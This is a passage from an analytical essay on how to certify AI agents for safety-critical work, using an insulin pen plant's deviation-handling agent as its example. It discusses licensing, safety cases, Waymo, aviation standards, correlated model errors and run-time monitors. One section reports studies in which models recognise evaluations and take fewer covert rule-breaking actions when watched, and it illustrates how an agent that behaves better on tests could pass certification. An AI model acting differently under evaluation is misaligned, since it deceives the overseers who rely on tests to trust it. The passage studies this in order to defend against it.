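The FDA's ten elements address part of this objection, since they include tests no medical board would set, such as whether a candidate gives the same answer to a paraphrased question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants makers to test defined tasks, identify where a system is unreliable, and state what uncertainty remains. Lenz thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Both have a point, but the FDA ties its tests to the device's intended use, so the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Even so, the word "competency" may lead readers to treat a pass on the ten elements as evidence of abilities that were not tested.

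### Copies that fail together

Licensing also works because doctors differ from one another. Suppose 500 patients see different doctors this year with the same rare presentation, and 2% of doctors would misjudge it. About ten patients are harmed, at different clinics. Suppose instead that a single licensed model sees all 500, and there is a 2% chance that it has a blind spot for this presentation. The expected number of patients harmed is still ten, but there is a 98% chance that nobody is harmed and a 2% chance that all 500 are. A comparison with the median clinician would not show this difference, because it measures only the average.

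Using identical copies of an agent also has advantages. Testing one copy of a fixed version tests them all, which isn't true of doctors from the same school, and a single correction reaches every clinic at once. These advantages help when someone finds a fault early, but they don't help the patients treated before then.

A second model could check the deviation agent, but it would miss more of the agent's errors if the two tended to err on the same reports. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that people often assume models from different companies will make different mistakes. If the agent and its checker each erred on 4% of reports independently, both would be wrong on 0.16%, or about 18 reports a year at the pen plant. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on 2.08%, or about 228 reports a year.

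Several studies suggest that the failures of different models are substantially correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, and concludes that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity.

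*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are more striking than the programming result but deserve less weight, because the models' errors on each question depend on the same unpredictable outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of 1 on this measure. The programming result doesn't have this flaw, since a correct program was available for every problem.

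Accountability is harder to copy than the examination. A doctor deciding whether to cut corners knows that doing so could end their career. Suspending a model's licence costs its developer money but does not deter the model itself in the middle of a case. It can still deter the developer, as Bressman and colleagues intend. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on their article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call responsibility and liability for the system's decisions "a thorny question" that the proposal leaves open. A suspended doctor's patients can see another doctor, but if a board suspends a model, every clinic that uses it loses it on the same day, including the rural centre with no doctors, so the board will be under heavy pressure not to act.

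### Arguing that a bounded use is safe

Driverless cars pose much the same problem as agents, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Their makers limit the car to a set of conditions, called the operational design domain, and argue in writing that it is safe enough within them. The domain might cover the streets of one city at up to 45 miles an hour, but not in snow.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe tests or a passing score. The developer must address long lists of hazards and difficult situations, or justify not addressing them, and an independent assessor must look for flaws in the argument. The developer must also define indicators that show, once the product is in use, when one of the argument's assumptions is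 false.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers try to make the known hazards safe, and to search for unknown ones by simulation and driving until the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits an agent well because no component has failed when the deviation agent under-rates a report, so a method that looks only for faults would find nothing to fix.

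The pen plant could write a safety case of this kind for a small domain. Suppose it let the agent close, alone, only deviations about scuffed or stained outer cartons. The main claim would be that this does not raise the chance of a harmful pen reaching a patient. The plant would then have to support four further claims:

- Only carton reports reach the agent, because operators fill in a form and ordinary code routes the reports.
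- A wrongly closed carton report can do little harm.
- The agent seldom closes one wrongly.
- If it starts to, the plant will find out and withdraw its permission.

An assessor would look for ways each claim could be false. For example, a carton might be stained because a refrigerator failed and dripped on it, and the insulin inside got warm. The operator truthfully reports a stained carton, the code routes the report correctly, and the agent closes the case when the batch should have been held. The plant could stop the agent from handling any carton that has been wet, and count how many carton reports turn out to involve temperature. That would fix this gap, though the assessor can't be sure it was the only one.

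Unlike a test score, a safety case shows such reasoning. Its weakness is that the company writing it wants it to succeed, so a great deal depends on the assessor. A persuasive case can also rest on a claim nobody has measured, such as how accurately operators fill in the form.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the US and has far more operating evidence than any maker of agents for factories or clinics. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the choice of comparison drivers affects the figure, but a difference that large over that distance is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average on the kinds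 of road they drove on.

The record is much weaker on deaths because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it matches the fatality rate of American drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far, and any fatal crash raises the required distance. Its software also changed many times over those miles, so some of the evidence comes from versions no longer in use.

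California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Fortune, several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, Carscoops reported.

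A human driver who has never seen a rolling police roadblock will usually work out what it means, but several self-driving cars entered the closure. Copies of the same system would be expected to fail in the same way. The situation was too rare to affect an average over 270 million miles, and the injury statistics could not have revealed the failure because nobody was hurt.

The episode also shows the benefit of a bounded domain. California could remove freeways from it and leave the rest in place, and a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. If the authority had certified the cars as competent drivers, it would have had no obvious part of the certificate to withdraw. The pen plant could likewise remove stained cartons from its agent's domain if they proved harder than expected. It would first have to notice the mistakes, though, and a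 wrongly closed deviation is much harder to spot than a car in a construction site.

### Building to requirements, as aviation does

Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for airborne software, a developer must show how the program was built and checked, rather than how often it fails. The number of objectives the developer must meet rises with the harm a failure could do, from 26 at the lowest level that has any to 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. For 30 of those 71, someone other than the author must do the checking.

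Every requirement must trace to the code that implements it, and all code must trace back to a requirement. Testers then measure which code their requirement-based tests have run. At the highest level, if a line of code runs only when pressure is low and a valve is open, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Code that no test reaches is a warning sign because it may do something nobody asked for.

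This method fails at the second step when applied to a language model. No individual parameter implements the requirement to rate stiff dose buttons as high severity, so there is nothing to trace. A single test exercises most of the network, so coverage provides almost no information. The search for unrequested functions also fails, because the plant never requested most of a general-purpose model's abilities.

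Aviation bodies are slowly adapting the method to machine learning, starting with easier cases. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The specifications set requirements for the data and the learning process as well as the finished code. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which begins with models trained on labelled data and frozen before use. Neither document was written for agents built on general-purpose language models. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration advises against treating AI as a person, which is close to the opposite of the licensing proposals.

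Engineers can still use aviation's method on the software around the model. In run-time assurance, a simple program built to the full standard monitors a complex one that nobody can fully verify, and takes over if the complex one leaves a safe range. At the pen plant, the monitor could block the agent from closing any case that isn't marked as a carton fault on the form, or any case linked to a batch on hold. The plant could trace and test that code completely. This works whenever a simple program can detect a dangerous action, such as an attempt to lift a hold. The monitor couldn't detect that the agent had closed a case for a bad reason.

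### Why testing cannot establish very rare failures

Aviation relies on process partly because the alternative is out of reach. Designers of large aircraft aim for catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To claim a rate below λ with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

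*t* = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the required failure-free test time *t* is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years without a failure, and the test would have to start again after any failure was fixed.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether running several independently written programs and taking a vote would avoid this problem. If three programs each failed once in 10,000 hours and failed together only by chance, the combination would be extremely reliable. But establishing that independence requires testing for simultaneous failures, which are too rare to observe. An earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) found that 27 separately written versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The studies of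 language models found the same pattern with models in place of programmers.

The pen plant can tolerate a failure rate far higher than one in a billion. But even to claim that the agent misses fewer than one in 100,000 serious deviations, the plant would need about 300,000 high-severity reports with no misses. It gets about 550 a year, so the test would last almost 550 years.

Faster testing only partly helps. The plant could have a model write 300,000 artificial reports and run the agent on them in a few days, but the results wouldn't show how often the agent fails on real reports. Evidence from design can justify more confidence than tests alone. Engineers can read the code of conventional flight software, for example, and see why a failure can't happen, but they mostly can't do this with a language model.

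### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations depend on software behaving the same way in a test as in use. Ordinary programs do, except for a few deliberately designed to cheat tests, but language models may not.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats. This is a problem for certification because an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use.

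*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. Models took fewer of these actions when they were aware of being evaluated, and the experiments showed that the awareness itself was a cause. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable.

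These studies concern misconduct more than ordinary accuracy, and none of them involved deviation reports. But even a small effect could badly distort an acceptance test. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of test cases as tests, perhaps because they are tidier than real reports, and makes mistakes on only 0.1% of those. It is wrong 3% of the time on everything else, including all real work. An agent with a 3% error rate on every case would get a perfect score on 299 cases about once in 9,000 attempts, while this one would do so about once in eight.

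The plant's best defence is to make the test indistinguishable from routine work. In a shadow deployment, the reports are real and arrive in the ordinary queue, so the agent can't tell from their content that it is being tested. An agent that takes actions is harder to test this way, because someone has to stop those actions from taking effect, and the agent may recognise a test if a tool accepts every command but changes nothing. The plant can compare the agent's logs from tests with those from routine use, and treat any difference in the number of searches or the error rate as a reason to distrust the test.

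### What each route could support for the deviation agent

An authority that examined the agent the way clinicians are examined could certify that one version, on a described mix of reports, investigates and classifies deviations at least as well as the plant's median engineer. That claim is testable, and for common deviations it might well be true. The certification would expire when the vendor changed the model. It also would not cover faults the plant had never seen, because an experienced engineer is trusted with those on the basis of general competence, which the test can't establish for a model. And because the agent could not be held accountable for its decisions, someone in the quality unit would have to sign for cases that nobody had read.

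Aviation's method supports stronger claims about a narrower range of the agent's behavior. An authority could certify with near certainty that the agent can't lift a hold, close a case outside its permitted group, or act without leaving a record, but this wouldn't show whether the agent closes the right cases.

Only the safety case could support certifying the agent to close cases on its own, because it can combine a measured error rate, hard limits in code and a limit on possible harm. Even for cartons, the evidence would be modest. Suppose a fifth of the plant's reports, or about 2,190 a year, concern cartons, and engineers reinvestigate a random tenth of those without seeing the agent's conclusion. Even if they found no mistakes in those 219 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1.4%, or about 30 wrongly closed cases a year. That is acceptable if a wrongly closed carton case is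 harmless, so the certificate would depend much more on the claim about harm than on the agent's ability.

The three routes, even combined, would not support certifying the agent as its vendor might describe it, able to close any deviation at the plant. The worst mistakes are too rare to measure, the agent's judgement can't be traced to requirements, and success on familiar reports is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones. An authority could certify the carton version, but that version is hardly open-ended and may not be worth having. Engineers spend about an hour a day on carton reports, at ten minutes each. The plant would save that hour, minus the time for reinvestigations, but would have to keep a safety case up to date for as long as the agent ran.
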